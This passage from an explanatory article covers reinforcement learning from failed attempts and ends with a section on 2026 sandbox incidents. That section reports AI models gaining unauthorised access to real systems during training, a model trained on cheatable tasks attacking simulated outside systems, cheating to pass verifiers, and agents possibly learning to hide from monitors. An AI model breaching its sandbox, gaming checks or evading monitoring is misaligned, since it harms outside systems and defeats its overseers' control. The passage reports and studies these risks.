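The correct number gains most because the model gave it the next-highest probability. If the model had given it only 1% and the other wrong number 39%, the correct number would gain 0.006 and the wrong one 0.234. The model learns from a failure what to avoid, and its existing knowledge determines what it does instead. An untrained car has no such knowledge, so a penalty for one action raises the other 90 about equally, including those that also lead into the wall.

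The experiment with Qwen3-4B supports this explanation. The model has a "thinking mode" in which it reasons at length before answering and solves 94.5% of the MATH problems on the first attempt. When it was trained with this mode switched off, training on wrong answers raised its accuracy to 94.0%, while training on correct answers brought no improvement. The model evidently had the ability already, and penalizing wrong answers made it available.

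Li and Shi's agents, by contrast, stopped solving tasks when a penalty was their only signal, because they could avoid it by doing nothing. In the mathematics experiment, a missing answer counts as wrong, so giving no answer does not avoid the penalty.

Penalties alone also worked only at first, and performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues prevented this decline by including the correct answers at a tenth of their normal weight. They mostly tested Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, so a model with less knowledge may gain much less from learning what to avoid.

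In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) describe another advantage of learning only from failures. Many simple checks can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A program that fails a test certainly has a fault, but one that passes three tests may just contain the three expected outputs. Rewarding every pass would reinforce this shortcut. The researchers therefore treat the correctness of passing answers as unknown and train the model only to make proven failures less likely. When no complete check was available, this improved pass@k over the comparison methods on programming, logic and mathematics problems.

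The method also scales each update by the share of answers in the group that the check has not rejected. If every answer fails, this share is zero, so the model presumably learns nothing from the group, as in GRPO. The result therefore supports training on failures when passing the check is not reliable evidence that an answer is correct, but it doesn't show that a model can learn from problems it never solves.

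### One wrong step in a long job

An agent that works with tools has many more chances to fail than a model that answers one question. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a single error ruins the job, the agent becomes less likely to finish the job with each step it adds.

| Steps in the job | Attempts that succeed | Groups of 8 in which every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
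| 50 | 8% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

The agent is equally competent at each step in all three rows, but on the longest job it learns almost nothing from GRPO. If it could fix half of its errors, it would complete 28% of the 50-step jobs, and only 7% of the groups would contain no success. Learning to recover therefore improves the agent's results and gives it more to learn from.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) trains models to recover from failed tool calls. When a call fails, the environment returns an error message and the agent may try again, up to 20 times per error in one of the test sets. The failed call becomes the start of an exercise, much like the impacts from which Hermeler and colleagues' drone learned to recover. A drone in the air has about a second to react, whereas a tool usually waits for the next command. But a tool call may already have deleted a file or sent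 a message, and a second attempt doesn't undo that.

If an agent's own attempts are too poor to learn from, developers can mix in an expert's successful attempts. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) notes that researchers have tested this mainly on single-answer tasks such as mathematics, so its value for long tool-use tasks is less certain.

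An agent can also learn from a failed job through written notes. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a language model reads the full record of a finished job and writes two sets of lessons, one about what worked and one about what to avoid. A failed job may contain good steps, so it can yield both. The model is instructed not to write a failure lesson when the agent acted sensibly but the tool returned an unhelpful response.

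Notes on a failed attempt can identify the one bad call among fifty, while GRPO penalises all fifty equally. But the model that writes the notes has to work out which step was the mistake without seeing the verifier's result. If it blames the wrong step, the agent's memory will contain a false lesson.

### Failures on real computers

An agent that types commands, unlike a simulated car, acts on a real computer even during training. Its mistakes are harmless only if that computer cannot affect anything outside itself, so developers try to confine the agent to an isolated environment called a *sandbox*.

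In 2026, this isolation failed several times. In July, OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In September, an agent that OpenAI was training in a supposedly closed environment reached an outside chatbot. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations, and another during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

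Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks were part of the cause. It found that tasks which invite cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to harmful behaviour. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why unsolvable tasks are dangerous, although Anthropic doesn't say which algorithm it uses. As long as all eight attempts in a group fail, the agent learns nothing from them. The first attempt to pass the verifier by cheating is its group's only success and gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest in the table.

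Anthropic tested its suspicion by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In scenarios where another language model supplied the results of every command, the trained model attacked simulated outside systems to complete its task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic says cheating in training was not the only cause.

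Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or an improved monitor was ready.

Yang and colleagues penalised their agents for triggering a robot safety filter, and the agents learned to keep away from obstacles. A language-model agent penalised by a monitor might instead learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic says it modified the monitor for training to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

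OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after the September incident. It resumed 11 days later, on October 1, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, and now trains these models without internet access. Anthropic has taken all its internal agent evaluations off the live internet until it is confident it can control and track the agents, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

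There is little independent evidence that the new barriers will hold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

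Isolation also changes what the agents can learn. Kitson (2026) describes in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* how OpenAI's models now practise on a stored copy of the web. An agent can learn to find information from stored pages, but these pages cannot process an order or change while the agent is reading them. Unless developers also simulate orders and page changes, the agent will make its first mistakes with them on live websites.
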